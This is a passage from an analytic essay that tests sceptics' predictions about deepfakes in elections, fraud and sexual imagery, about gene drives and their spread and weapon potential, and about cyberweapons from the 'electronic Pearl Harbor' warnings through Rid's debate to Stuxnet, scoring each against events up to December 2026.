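The closest match to Chesney and Citron's 2018 warning came in Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, an audio clip spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. Slovak law restricts campaigning and media coverage just before an election, which made the clip harder to rebut. Chesney and Citron had described almost exactly this scenario, and the timing also fits the tailored fake Hwang described.

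Šimečka's party lost by about five percentage points. To change who came first, the clip would have had to switch roughly one voter in forty from his party to the winner's. That is possible, but far more than the experiments on campaigning suggest. Carlyon reported that the victims said the fake hadn't altered the course of the election, and that one monitoring group had flagged 345,000 other posts containing election disinformation. The victims' view is weak evidence, since a politician who blames a hoax for his defeat looks like a bad loser. Nobody has isolated the clip's effect, and it is probably too late to do so.

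In January 2024, up to 20,000 people in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant had hired a New Orleans street magician to make the recording, which the magician said took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. Biden won the primary easily, and there is no good evidence that the call kept many people at home.

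### Counting the fakes of 2024

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They sorted the cases by whether the maker meant to deceive, and estimated what the deceptive ones would have cost to make without AI.

Of the 78 cases, 39 involved no intent to deceive. In one, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used an AI copy of it to talk to voters. In Venezuela, journalists used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. The other 39 cases were deceptive, including four financial scams. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that an editor or an actor could have produced each of the 39 without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. The News Literacy Project, which catalogued false claims about the US election, found seven times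 as many cheap edits made without AI as AI fakes. In Bangladesh, the ratio was more than 20 to 1.

Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, so they were evaluating their own prediction. Their database also contains only fakes that somebody noticed. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund has 133 entries, though it starts in September 2023. Neither list measures how many votes a fake changed, and a single convincing fake could matter more than many poor ones.

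The Alan Turing Institute also found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes research that supports the claim that cheap methods are enough to deceive people. PolitiFact quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that AI did not drive two of the biggest falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. But it also quotes a researcher who thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility.

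Sceptics gave different reasons for the calm in 2024. Two weeks before the US vote, PolitiFact's Lou Jacobson told USC Annenberg that "AI just isn't good enough yet" and called it a problem for later years. If he was right, better software should have brought more trouble. Kapoor and Narayanan thought it would not, because people mostly accept false stories that fit what they already believe, even when the forgery is crude.

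### The 2026 midterms

The next American elections tested this disagreement, because campaigns used far more AI-generated material. Franz and Ridout (2026) gave the count for early October in their title, *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*. By the middle of the month, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found more than 220 such ads. Most carried no AI disclosure, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). The project later estimated spending at more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 elections, according to Shuham's *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (2026).

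That is an enormous increase, but the total covers any ad that AI "generated or enhanced", including many that would not deceive anyone. The total is also less than 1 per cent of the $15 billion or more that Americans spent on the 2024 election cycle.

One of the main targets was James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) describes a series of AI ads from a conservative nonprofit. His Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, ran one too, and Talarico complained that it put "words in my mouth" (CBS News, *James Talarico says Ken Paxton is "lying to the people of Texas"*, 2026). He then made the fakes an issue in his own ads. In one, he walked through a warehouse full of televisions playing the attacks and denied them one by one. Another carried the label "Made by humans, not AI."

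Talarico won, though Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported for NPR that he had been among the most deepfaked candidates of the year. An election result can't show that the ads didn't sway voters, as the headline claims. Republicans lost heavily across the ballot, so Talarico may have lost votes to the ads and still won. But no Democrat had won a statewide race in Texas since 1994, so ads with a devastating effect would probably have stopped him.

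No study published by early December appears to have measured how these ads affected votes. A good study would compare similar places that saw different numbers of AI ads, or randomly choose which voters see the ads. Researchers often wait months for the official records of who voted.

### Whether rules and attention kept 2024 calm

Some people reply to the sceptics that 2024 was quiet because so many people had prepared for trouble. The New Republic describes one such effort, an accord that OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft and others signed in Munich in February 2024, promising to prevent, detect and label deceptive election content. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that campaign operatives also feared a public backlash in 2024, and that objections have since become less of a deterrent.

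New laws did much less. Schneier complained before the 2024 vote that the two federal agencies able to act had delayed. In July, the FCC proposed requiring television and radio ads to disclose their use of AI. The proposal came too late to take effect before early voting, and the FCC had no power over streaming or social media.

Dale Leal noted in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) that there was still no federal rule. Texas had a law against election deepfakes, but Common Dreams reported that it covered only state races and only the last 30 days before an election, so it did not apply to an earlier ad against a Senate candidate. Campaigns had become much less afraid of using AI ads, and the number of ads rose sharply. This suggests that caution had kept the number down in 2024. But the ads had no obvious effect on the 2026 results, so caution probably did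 not protect the 2024 results. Simple edits, such as slowing down a video, support the same conclusion, because the Munich accord did nothing to stop them.

One weakness of this comparison is that voters in 2026 had seen many more fakes and may have become harder to fool. If that explains the result, it supports Hwang's 2018 prediction that news coverage would make the public more wary. Also, as far as is publicly known, nobody in 2026 repeated the Slovak trick with a convincing video in a close race.

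### The liar's dividend

Coverage that makes people wary of deepfakes can also make them doubt things that are true. Chesney and Citron called this the "liar's dividend" because a guilty person can dismiss a real recording as fake once everybody knows that video can be faked.

At the end of 2018, after President Ali Bongo of Gabon had been out of public view for months, the government released a video of his New Year address to show that he was well. Many people thought the video was fake, and soldiers attempted a coup a week later, but nobody has shown that the video was altered. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves* (2019) uses the case to show how the mere idea of deepfakes can undermine trust. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that AI had produced a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris. The Atlantic Council (2024) pointed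 out that thousands of people had been there and that journalists had taken their own pictures.

The liar's dividend, the benefit of being able to dismiss real evidence as fake, should be largest for secret recordings of two people in a room, because these are harder to verify than an event that thousands of people attended. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that experts had the same worry before the midterms. The size of the dividend is unknown, but the sceptics' arguments about persuasion give little reassurance, because the liar only has to give supporters an excuse to keep their existing beliefs.

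### How the denials stand

The sceptics denied that deepfakes would change election results, that political operators would use them in large numbers, that convincing fakes were easy to make, and that crude fakes would often get past detection.

| Question | The denial | Events to December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election effect | Simon and Altay, 2025: AI will not upend elections | No documented case; the effect of the Slovak clip is unknown | Held |
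| Volume, 2018 | Hwang's bet: no viral political deepfake by the end of the year | None | Held |
| Volume, 2020 | Hwang in Undark: no significant appearance in the 2020 elections | Cheap edits dominated | Held |
| Volume, no deadline | Brandom in The Verge: political operators have no use for deepfakes | More than 220 AI ads in the 2026 midterms | Failed, after 7 years |
| Realism | RAND, 2023: lifelike video takes huge resources | Realistic campaign video by March 2026 | Held for 2023 only |
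| Detection | Hwang, 2020: detection can keep crude fakes largely at bay | Fakes are common, but few seem to have misled many voters | Unresolved |

The judgment that deepfakes had no large effect on elections does not rest on hindsight alone. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and a colleague had already made the same case before the US vote, in *AI's impact on elections is being overblown* (MIT Technology Review, September 2024). Nobody can rule out, however, that a fake has tipped some close local race.

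Brandom wrote that a wave of political deepfakes could "pop up tomorrow to prove me wrong", but that he was sceptical. The wave came seven years later, more from official campaigns and their allies than from the anonymous trolls he had in mind. Campaigns evidently thought the ads were useful, but whether they were is still an open question.

Carlyon was describing the technology of 2023, when a famous fake of Tom Cruise had needed months of training and a skilled impersonator. He did not say these limits would last, and they have not. Common Dreams quotes the founder of a detection company who thought an ad that Senate Republicans released in March 2026 was realistic enough to influence even savvy viewers. She has a commercial interest in that view, but it is hard to dispute that the technology has improved.

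### Sexual images and fraud

Most of the documented harm from deepfakes has been unrelated to elections. In September 2019 the company Deeptrace found about 15,000 deepfake videos online, 96 per cent of them pornographic, according to Stab's *Hackers Post Deep Fake Of 2x World Champ Tom Carroll*. Making a deepfake then took some skill and a powerful computer. Samantha Cole, the journalist who first reported on deepfakes, told Science Friday that people can now download an app advertised on social media to make one.

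At the turn of 2026, users of the social network X found that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would undress people in ordinary photographs on request and post the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate is rough, but even a tenth of that total would far exceed the number of election deepfakes on any list. Grok's developer, xAI, restricted the feature in January after governments in several countries objected.

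Fraud is the other large harm. Fortune reported that in 2024 criminals used a deepfake of a chief financial officer to trick a British engineering and design firm out of $25 million. Other scams target the public. DFRLab's *Crypto-scam hosts pop-up livestream featuring a deepfaked Elon Musk* (2024) traced an operation that took over popular YouTube channels, disguised them as Tesla's and showed a fake Musk asking for cryptocurrency. Some victims of similar scams have each lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Reliable totals are hard to find, partly because victims often don't know how the criminals made the voice or the face.

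The sceptics' reasons for expecting calm elections don't apply to deepfake fraud or fake sexual images. A fraudster needs to fool only one person for an hour, in private, with no rival campaign or fact-checker watching. A sexual image can humiliate its victim even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake, so better detection helps only if somebody then removes the image.

Chesney and Citron warned of both from the start. In their February 2018 essay, they discussed fake sex videos and blackmail before turning to elections, and wrote that stalkers were "sure to use" such videos to torment people. In the longer article, they added identity theft and fake kidnapping calls, and predicted that most victims of the sexual fakes would be women. Some people who dismissed the election scenario also recognized the harm from sexual fakes. Brandom wrote in 2019 that the real damage was happening in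 pornography, and that most coverage had treated it as "an embarrassing sideshow".

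## Gene drives: doubts about spread and about weapons

Armed drones and deepfakes reached the public soon after engineers learned to make them cheaply, but gene drives have not. Biologists built the first ones based on modern gene editing in 2015, and there is no public record of a release in the wild since. Most of the evidence about them therefore comes from calculations and experiments on caged mosquitoes.

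A gene drive is a genetic element that more than half of an organism's offspring inherit. Animals carry chromosomes in pairs and pass on one of each pair at random, so a gene on only one of the two normally passes to half of the offspring. Some natural genes exceed that share by copying themselves onto the partner chromosome. In 2003 the biologist Austin Burt proposed controlling pests and diseases by building genes that do the same.

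That was very hard before CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a place the user chooses. A CRISPR drive cuts the partner chromosome, the cell repairs the break by copying the drive from the other chromosome, and nearly all the offspring then inherit it. *Risks associated with CRISPR homing gene drive* (Courtier-Orgogozo, 2025) lists ten species in which researchers have shown this, including mice, two yeasts and four kinds of mosquito. Some drives are meant to alter a population, for example by making mosquitoes unable to carry malaria, and others are meant to suppress it by spreading infertility.

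### How fast a drive spreads

The simplest model assumes that animals mate at random and that the drive costs its carriers nothing. Let p be the drive's frequency, meaning the share of chromosomes that carry it, and let c be the conversion rate, the fraction of partner chromosomes that it manages to convert. A share p(1 − p) of all chromosomes are ordinary ones sitting opposite a drive, and a fraction c of those switch. The frequency in the next generation is therefore

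p′ = p + c·p(1 − p)

If the drive starts at a frequency of 1 per cent and converts 90 per cent of the ordinary gene copies it is paired with (c = 0.9), its frequency rises to 1.9 per cent in the first generation, then to 3.6, 6.7, 12, 22, 37 and, in the seventh, 58 per cent. By the tenth it is above 99 per cent. Under ordinary inheritance (c = 0), it stays at 1 per cent.

Seven generations take several months in mosquitoes but nearly two centuries in humans. Starting with 1 per cent of the human population would mean editing about 80 million people. Starting with one edited person, the same formula gives about 35 generations, or most of a thousand years.

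Real drives usually reduce their carriers' reproductive success. Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, give the condition for a rare drive to spread anyway: f(1 + c) > 1, where f is a carrier's reproductive success relative to a normal animal's and c is the drive's conversion rate. Laboratories had reported conversion rates from about 0.37 to 0.99. At the lowest rate, a drive can spread even if it reduces its carriers' reproductive success by up to 27 per cent, and at the highest, by nearly half.

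### The inventors' warning

The people who first proposed CRISPR drives were also the first to warn about them. Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues published the idea in *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* in July 2014, before anyone had built such a drive. Kevin Esvelt, then a Harvard researcher, had kept the idea to himself for a month, according to *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*, and a San Diego group that reached it independently had considered not publishing at all.

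Esvelt and colleagues worried mainly about a release by accident, or by one country without its neighbours' consent. They wrote of a "near-certainty of spread across political borders", and noted that several published designs could drive a sensitive species to extinction. They thought a second drive could overwrite a bad one but might not undo the ecological damage done in the meantime. Esvelt and a New Zealand colleague, Gemmell, returned to the danger in *Conservation demands safe gene drive* (2017), which responded to reports that New Zealand was considering drives against its rats, possums and stoats, and discussed how a self-propagating drive might spread by accident.

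The second warning was about deliberate harm. In August 2014 David Gurwitz, a geneticist at Tel Aviv University, argued in a letter to the journal Science that gene drives could be misused and that scientists should keep the technical details confidential. Esvelt and a colleague defended openness in a reply. The main reason, already given in the July paper, was that any laboratory skilled in CRISPR could try to build a drive by adapting Burt's proposal, which was by then more than ten years old.

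The press made the second warning far more vivid. Quartz's *This could be the next weapon of mass destruction* described a scenario in which a terrorist makes every mosquito bite lethal. Another article, *Gene drives: The good, the bad, and the hype*, described the fear of bioweapons that would spread "more quickly, cheaply, and globally" than traditional ones. The arithmetic above counts against "quickly", because influenza spreads around the world in months, while a drive in mosquitoes needs months just to take over the population where it starts.

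### Resistance

The most common technical doubt was that evolution would stop a drive. A cell sometimes repairs the cut made by the drive by joining the loose ends, which leaves a small mutation that prevents the drive from cutting there again and makes the chromosome resistant. If the drive harms its carriers, resistant animals have more young and in time replace them. Esvelt and colleagues had already described this problem in 2014.

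In early 2017 the population geneticists Robert Unckless, Andrew Clark and Philipp Messer calculated that resistance to standard CRISPR drives was almost inevitable in most natural populations. They allowed for exceptions, such as when resistance itself harms the animal. The same year, Douglas Drury and colleagues found that most of the flour beetle populations they examined already had DNA variants at the sites a drive would cut. They concluded that even a rare variant could reduce or eliminate a drive's effect. A team at Imperial College London then reported that a suppression drive in caged mosquitoes spread rapidly for four generations, but became less common over the full 25 generations of the experiment as resistant mutations spread.

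Many of these scientists wanted gene drives to work, above all against malaria, and resistance was an obstacle. Most were not trying to reassure anyone. But resistance also sounded like a safety feature, and Noble and colleagues complained that some recent articles had implied it could serve as one in experiments.

They answered with a model. Two of them, Esvelt and the Harvard geneticist George Church, had also co-written the paper that raised the alarm. They agreed that resistance would keep a drive from reaching every animal in a large population, but pointed out that it could still spread widely. In simulations with a moderate conversion rate of 0.5 and a 10 per cent burden, releasing ten animals into a population of 500 almost guaranteed that the drive would take hold. Its average peak stayed below 10 per cent only if more than half of the population was resistant at the start.

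Noble and colleagues also simulated five small linked populations, with one animal migrating every two generations on average, and found that a drive was virtually certain to escape from the first population. The model covers only drives that alter a population, because a suppression drive may wipe out its hosts before it reaches another population. It also leaves out local ecology. In species with large broods, such as mosquitoes, releasing seven animals has only about the same effect as releasing one in the basic model. Resistance still can't be counted on as a safety feature, but these limits make the result a poor guide to any particular escape.

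In September 2018 Kyros Kyrou and colleagues at Imperial College reported a cage experiment that changed the argument. They aimed a suppression drive at a gene in the malaria mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* that apparently cannot change without ruining female fertility. In two caged populations, the drive started on one chromosome in eight. Within 7 to 11 generations every mosquito carried it, and both populations died out. A formula that assumes the drive does not harm its carriers predicts about six generations from that starting point, so this drive was a little slower, as one would expect if it sterilises females. No resistant mutation took hold. Courtier-Orgogozo reports that populations also collapsed within a year in later experiments with bigger indoor cages and mosquitoes of mixed ages.

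In less than two years, the mosquito drive proved wrong anyone who had read the 2017 papers as ruling out a drive that could take over a population. Unckless, Clark and Messer had named an exception that covered this drive.

Cage experiments can't establish what would happen outdoors. Suppose a harmless mutation that confers resistance to the drive turns up once in a million mosquitoes. Researchers who keep several hundred at a time for a dozen generations will probably never see it, but a wild population of hundreds of millions would have hundreds of copies straight away. Wild mosquitoes also include cryptic species, which look identical but don't interbreed, and Courtier-Orgogozo notes that one of these could move into habitat a drive had cleared. The 2023 modelling paper *Harnessing Wolbachia cytoplasmic incompatibility alleles for confined gene drive* still listed resistance as an obstacle.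 Doubts about spread remain, but they now concern how far a drive would spread and for how long.

### Slow, visible and limited to sex

The case against gene drives as weapons came from Esvelt too. The July 2014 paper asked whether drives could alter human populations and answered, "Not unless we wait for many centuries." It gave three general reasons why drives are hard to misuse, and Esvelt has repeated versions of them since:

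- They are slow, because they spread only from parent to offspring.
- They are visible, because anyone who sequences the DNA of an affected animal can find the drive.
- They need a target that reproduces sexually, which excludes all viruses and bacteria.

Esvelt and colleagues also doubted that a drive could get into livestock or crops without the consent of farmers and breeders. Cattle breeders keep genetic records and use artificial insemination, and seed farms control what most growers in rich countries plant. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Gene Drives*, reached a similar view from the defender's side and put detection first among the advantages. (It also listed bacteria among the possible targets, which is a mistake.)

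These arguments are strong for humans and fairly strong for cattle. They are weaker where farmers save their own seed and breed their own animals, as many in poorer countries do, and weakest for insects. Mosquitoes and crop pests reproduce sexually, produce a new generation within weeks, and have no breeder monitoring them. Few countries routinely sequence their mosquitoes, so a drive could spread unnoticed. An attacker might also be willing to wait several years for it to spread.

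A government would probably be reluctant to use a gene drive as a weapon because it could not control where the drive spread. Esvelt and colleagues worried that an accidentally released drive would spread across borders. A hostile drive would spread the same way and reach the country that released it, unless the insect did not live there. Terrorists might care less about that, but they would have to wait months or years for an effect that people might blame on a bad season.

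iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer living things, had expected to have several years to write a policy on gene drives. *iGEM and Gene Drives* reports that a team from the University of Minnesota tried to build a drive for its 2016 project, eleven months after a paper showed that one worked in yeast. The students got some components to work but not the drive. They had thought about safety and proposed a second drive to reverse the first, but iGEM still considers the project a near miss. The episode suggests that skill is less of a barrier than the organisers thought, though getting some parts to work is far from producing an insect that survives and breeds outdoors.

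*CRISPR-Cas and Its Wide-Ranging Applications* reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put $65 million into a programme called Safe Genes in 2017, partly to find ways of controlling and reversing gene drives. The funding shows concern about misuse and interest in the technology itself, but it does not show that anyone had found a plausible plot. Around the time of the 2016 review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention, NTI's *November BWC Review Conference Tackles Major Biosecurity Developments Gene Drives* noted that nobody had yet done a security risk assessment of misuse.

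### Where drives stand in late 2026

The closest thing to a field release of a gene drive was a release of modified mosquitoes that did not carry one. Target Malaria, a research consortium supported by the Gates Foundation, plans to work up to gene drives in stages. On 11 August 2025 it released about 16,000 male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan in Burkina Faso. They carried a modification that makes nearly all their offspring male but is inherited in the ordinary way and dies out. Target Malaria (2025) said that it had permits from two national agencies, approval from an ethics committee and the agreement of the villages.

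A week later the police arrived at the research institute. *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025) cites the minutes of a meeting at which scientists complained that officers had treated them like criminals and searched everyone in case they had mosquitoes in their pockets. On 22 August the government ended the project's work in the country. The institute killed its remaining mosquitoes, and officials sprayed the village with insecticide. *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (APA News, 2025) reported that a local coalition that monitors biotechnology had campaigned against the release. The halt also upset the plans of researchers in Uganda, according to *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research* (Nakkazi, 2025).

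Noble and colleagues warned in 2018 that an unauthorised escape could turn the public against tools that might save millions of lives. The backlash in Burkina Faso instead followed an authorised release of mosquitoes that could not spread their modification, so scientific caution about gene drives did not prevent the social damage Noble's group feared. That damage matters because malaria was killing more than 650,000 people a year when the 2014 paper came out. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* criticises some campaigners for describing the risks of gene drives vividly and the risks of doing nothing hardly at all.

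International bodies have slowed gene drives without banning them. In November 2018 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty that the United States has not ratified, adopted a text on releases that calls for the "free, prior and informed consent" of indigenous peoples and local communities. In 2024 they welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of organisms with engineered gene drives. In October 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments and conservation groups, narrowly voted down a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species.

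Health agencies don't seem to be in a hurry to adopt gene drives either. Adalja (2026), in *The Mosquito Man Was Right*, criticised the Pan American Health Organization for not mentioning them in its November 2026 malaria plan. The same month, the news site SciDev.Net described gene-drive research as "nearing Africa" in *Malaria control* (2026).

### Verdicts on spread and on weapons

Doubts about whether gene drives would spread need to be judged separately from doubts about their use as weapons, because a drive could spread through a wild population and still be useless to an attacker.

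| What the experts denied | Link | Events to December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard drives can escape resistance in most wild populations (2017) | Capability | Resistance beat an early drive in cages but not the 2018 one; no known release | Unresolved |
| A drive could alter humanity in less than many centuries (2014) | Capability | Human generations are as long as ever | Held |
| A drive could enter livestock or crops without breeders' consent (2014) | Failure of defences | No known attempt | Unresolved |

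The experts' judgment about humans is almost certainly right, because it rests on arithmetic, but few serious people had claimed otherwise. Their judgment about livestock and crops is not scored as "held", because although no such attack has happened, nobody is known to have tried one. The warning that deserves most attention is about a hostile drive in insects. None of the reasons given in 2014 clearly rules that out, so there is no judgment to score.

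### Did the scientists' own precautions avert harm?

Gene drive researchers set up safeguards unusually early. In 2015 Esvelt and Ethan Bier, from the rival group in San Diego, brought together 26 experts from every major group known to be working on drives. According to the Wyss Institute's *Safeguarding gene drives*, they unanimously recommended precautions for laboratory work. One simple precaution from the 2014 paper is to study tropical mosquitoes in places too cold for them to survive outside. Funders followed in 2017, when *Principles for gene drive research* (Emerson, James and colleagues) set out principles on behalf of the research's sponsors and supporters.

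Without the early warning and the precautions, some laboratory would quite possibly have let a gene drive escape by now. Fruit flies get out of ordinary laboratories easily, and in the model by Noble and colleagues, a handful of escaped carriers can be enough to spread a drive. There is little evidence, though, that the precautions averted a disaster. Noble and colleagues thought most laboratory drives unlikely to cause ecological changes, because researchers don't design them to alter how an animal behaves towards other species, and because most would fade.

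Rules about laboratory confinement can't explain the absence of attacks, because they don't bind someone who wants the drive to get out. More likely reasons are those Esvelt gave in 2014 and the difficulty of breeding an engineered insect that thrives outdoors. Scientists did not adopt the secrecy that Gurwitz wanted. Twelve years of open publication without a known attack is modest evidence that they did not need it, although an attack using a slow drive in an insect that nobody sequences could go unnoticed for a while.

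## Cyberweapons: doubts about blackouts and cyberwar

Doubts about cyberweapons have had a much harder test than doubts about gene drives, because governments have been attacking each other with malicious software for most of this century, while there is no known attack with a gene drive. Malicious software has wrecked machines, cut power to hundreds of thousands of people and cost companies billions of dollars. Most of the experts who said that a cyber catastrophe would not happen are still right, because few of them denied that software could do those things.

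### The electronic Pearl Harbor

The catastrophe is usually named after Pearl Harbor, the Japanese surprise attack on Hawaii in December 1941 that killed about 2,400 Americans. The journalist Joshua Green wrote in Washington Monthly in 2002 that the technology writer Winn Schwartau coined "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991 to promote a novel. Schwartau also used the phrase before Congress in June 1991, when he described government and commercial computers as practically defenceless.

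Others soon took it up. In 1995 Ronald Gove of the defence contractor SAIC said that an attacker needed only "a PC, a modem, a little skill and a lot of patience", according to Elon University's collection of old predictions. In 1997 the Pentagon ran a secret exercise called Eligible Receiver, in which 30 to 35 government specialists played the attackers. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said that the Pentagon hadn't really let them take down the country's power system but had made them prove they knew how. The results were classified, and Prospect's *electro paranoia* describes them as a source of lasting dispute.

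After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the warnings focused on terrorists. Tom Ridge, the homeland security director, said terrorists could shut down a power grid without a bomb. Richard Clarke, the White House adviser on cybersecurity, said an attack would be "much, much worse than Pearl Harbor".

Leon Panetta, then defence secretary, gave the most detailed official warning in October 2012. He described attackers derailing trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminating the water of major cities and shutting down power across large parts of the country. He expected physical destruction and loss of life.

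### Smith, Lewis and Green

George Smith, who edited a newsletter on computer security, attacked the evidence in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 1998. He disputed the claim that hackers had broken into Pentagon computers 250,000 times in 1995. The Pentagon had about 500 reports of intrusions, assumed that victims reported only one intrusion in 500, and multiplied accordingly. Smith also pointed out that the people issuing the warnings often stood to gain from them. An executive at SAIC, Gove's employer, was a main author of a 1997 report that urged the government to spend $580 million on computer security research.

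Smith's technical argument was that no viruses had "shown any utility as weapons", because no virus writer could foresee the variety of systems a virus would meet, and because viruses infect friends as readily as enemies. He thought a serious attack would need an insider's knowledge, and that an insider could do more damage with a hammer. He was more careful about the power grid, allowing that there might be a problem but wanting proof before he believed Hamre.

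James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote *Assessing the Risks of Cyber Terrorism, Cyber War and Other Cyber Threats* (2002) about how much damage a cyberattack would do. He mostly did not question whether attackers could carry one out, but he denied that defences would fail for long or that the harm would reach the scale of Pearl Harbor. He compared cyberattacks with the failures that utilities routinely handle, such as the many American power cuts caused by falling trees. Hackers had not yet caused any. More than 3,000 companies supplied the country's electricity, using different technologies, so an attacker would have to find weaknesses in many systems, and even then "might only disrupt service for a few hours".

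That argument also qualifies the idea that software is trivial to produce. Copying a program is free, but a weapon built for one power company may be useless against another.

Lewis's historical evidence was the bombing of Germany in the Second World War, when German industrial output rose for two years despite attacks far heavier than any a hacker could manage. He was also unusually clear about what would make him more worried, mainly utilities moving their control systems onto the internet, which he thought seemed guaranteed because it saved money.

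Green's article, published shortly before Lewis's paper, was mainly about access. "There is no such thing as cyberterrorism," he wrote, meaning that nobody had ever used a computer to kill. Martin Libicki of RAND told him that the hard part was "doing it and having any real consequence", rather than breaking in. Green's best evidence was a war game at the US Naval War College that July. Officials reportedly concluded that terrorists would need $200 million, five years of preparation and a country's intelligence resources.

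Route Fifty's *A digital Pearl Harbor might not be so easy* (2002) reported on the same game and quoted organisers who came away thinking such an attack was possible. Both readings are fair, because $200 million was far beyond the means of most terrorist groups but well within those of many governments. Maura Conway, in *Cyberterrorism*, put the sceptical case more carefully than Green did. She argued only that cyberterrorism had not happened yet, not that it could not or would not happen.

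### Rid's definition of war

Thomas Rid, then at King's College London, objected to the word "war". In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, which appeared in the Journal of Strategic Studies in February 2012, he argued that cyberwar had never happened, was not happening and was unlikely to happen. He started from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who defined war as an act of force to compel an enemy to do our will. From this Rid took three conditions, and an act of war has to meet all of them:

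- It is violent, which for Rid meant that it could kill somebody on at least one side.
- It is instrumental, so the violence is a means of making the enemy do something.
- It is political, so it serves a larger purpose, and at some point one side has to be identifiable as responsible.

Rid reviewed the known cases and concluded that every politically motivated cyberattack on record was a new form of sabotage, espionage or subversion. In 2007 attackers repeatedly knocked Estonian government, bank and news websites offline during a quarrel with Russia over a Soviet war memorial. The attacks were political, but they weren't violent and no state claimed them. Similar attacks accompanied Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008, but soldiers did the fighting. Stuxnet, a program that broke Iranian nuclear equipment, came closest to an act of war, but Rid classed it as sabotage.

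Rid therefore did not deny that code could break things or that states would use it that way. He denied only the last link, and in an unusual sense, because his claim was about the kind of harm cyberattacks would do. A blackout of any size contradicts him only if it meets his three conditions.

### Stone's reply

In *Cyber War Will Take Place!* (2013), Rid's colleague John Stone accused him of conflating force, violence and lethality. Clausewitz held that war requires force. Force can break objects without hurting people, and Stone argued that breaking objects is also violence.

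Stone's example was the American bombing of Schweinfurt in 1943. Two raids killed 203 and 276 people on the ground, but the aim was to destroy the factories that made nearly all of Germany's ball bearings. Stone wrote that if attacks on things are only sabotage, then so is much of Western warfare since then, because Western countries try to wreck the enemy's equipment and spare lives. He also saw no reason why an act of war must have a known author. He answered the objection that typing isn't force by comparing typing to sliding a stiletto between somebody's ribs, where the sharp point turns a small push into a deadly wound.

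Stone's Schweinfurt example is a weak objection to Rid, who required only that an act be potentially lethal, because the raids killed 479 people on the ground. Stone is more convincing about attribution. Most people would see a secret attack that killed thousands as war long before anyone proved who had launched it.

Rid (2013), in *More Attacks, Less Violence*, replied that code, unlike a stiletto, can't hurt a body directly. It has no explosive charge, so it can only release energy already in the target, such as that of a spinning turbine. He also claimed that cyberattacks make the world less violent, because they let states sabotage and spy without sending anyone to plant a bomb.

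### Gartzke on what an attacker gains

In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), the political scientist Erik Gartzke asked why anyone would launch such an attack. He granted that shutting down power grids or closing airports "could be tremendously costly". But he argued that engineers would repair most of the damage quickly, so the balance of power between the two countries would hardly change unless the attacker followed up with soldiers or bombs.

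Gartzke illustrated this with an imaginary Pearl Harbor in which Japan's bombs disable American ships for only a few days or weeks. Japan would have gained almost nothing by starting a war with a stronger country, so its leaders probably would not have attacked. The real attack was a strategic disaster for Japan even though the damage was permanent.

He thought threats don't work well either. A government that wants to frighten an enemy with a cyberweapon has to prove that the weapon works, and the enemy learns from the proof what to fix. Gartzke called such weapons "use and lose" capabilities. He concluded that cyberattacks would mostly help strong states against weak ones, the reverse of what the Pearl Harbor warnings implied.

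### Machines and blackouts

By then there was already good evidence that code could destroy machinery. In March 2007, in an experiment known as Aurora, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory sent harmful commands to a 27-ton diesel generator, which shook, poured out smoke and stopped for good. This showed that commands alone could wreck heavy equipment. But the engineers owned the generator and controlled its connections, advantages no enemy would have, so the experiment did not show whether an outsider could gain the access needed to send such commands.

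Stuxnet answered the second question. It damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. The Institute for Science and International Security, which tracks nuclear programmes, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges there in late 2009 or early 2010. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither has formally admitted it. An insider with a hammer would have been caught after breaking one or two machines, whereas Stuxnet worked for months before outsiders identified it.

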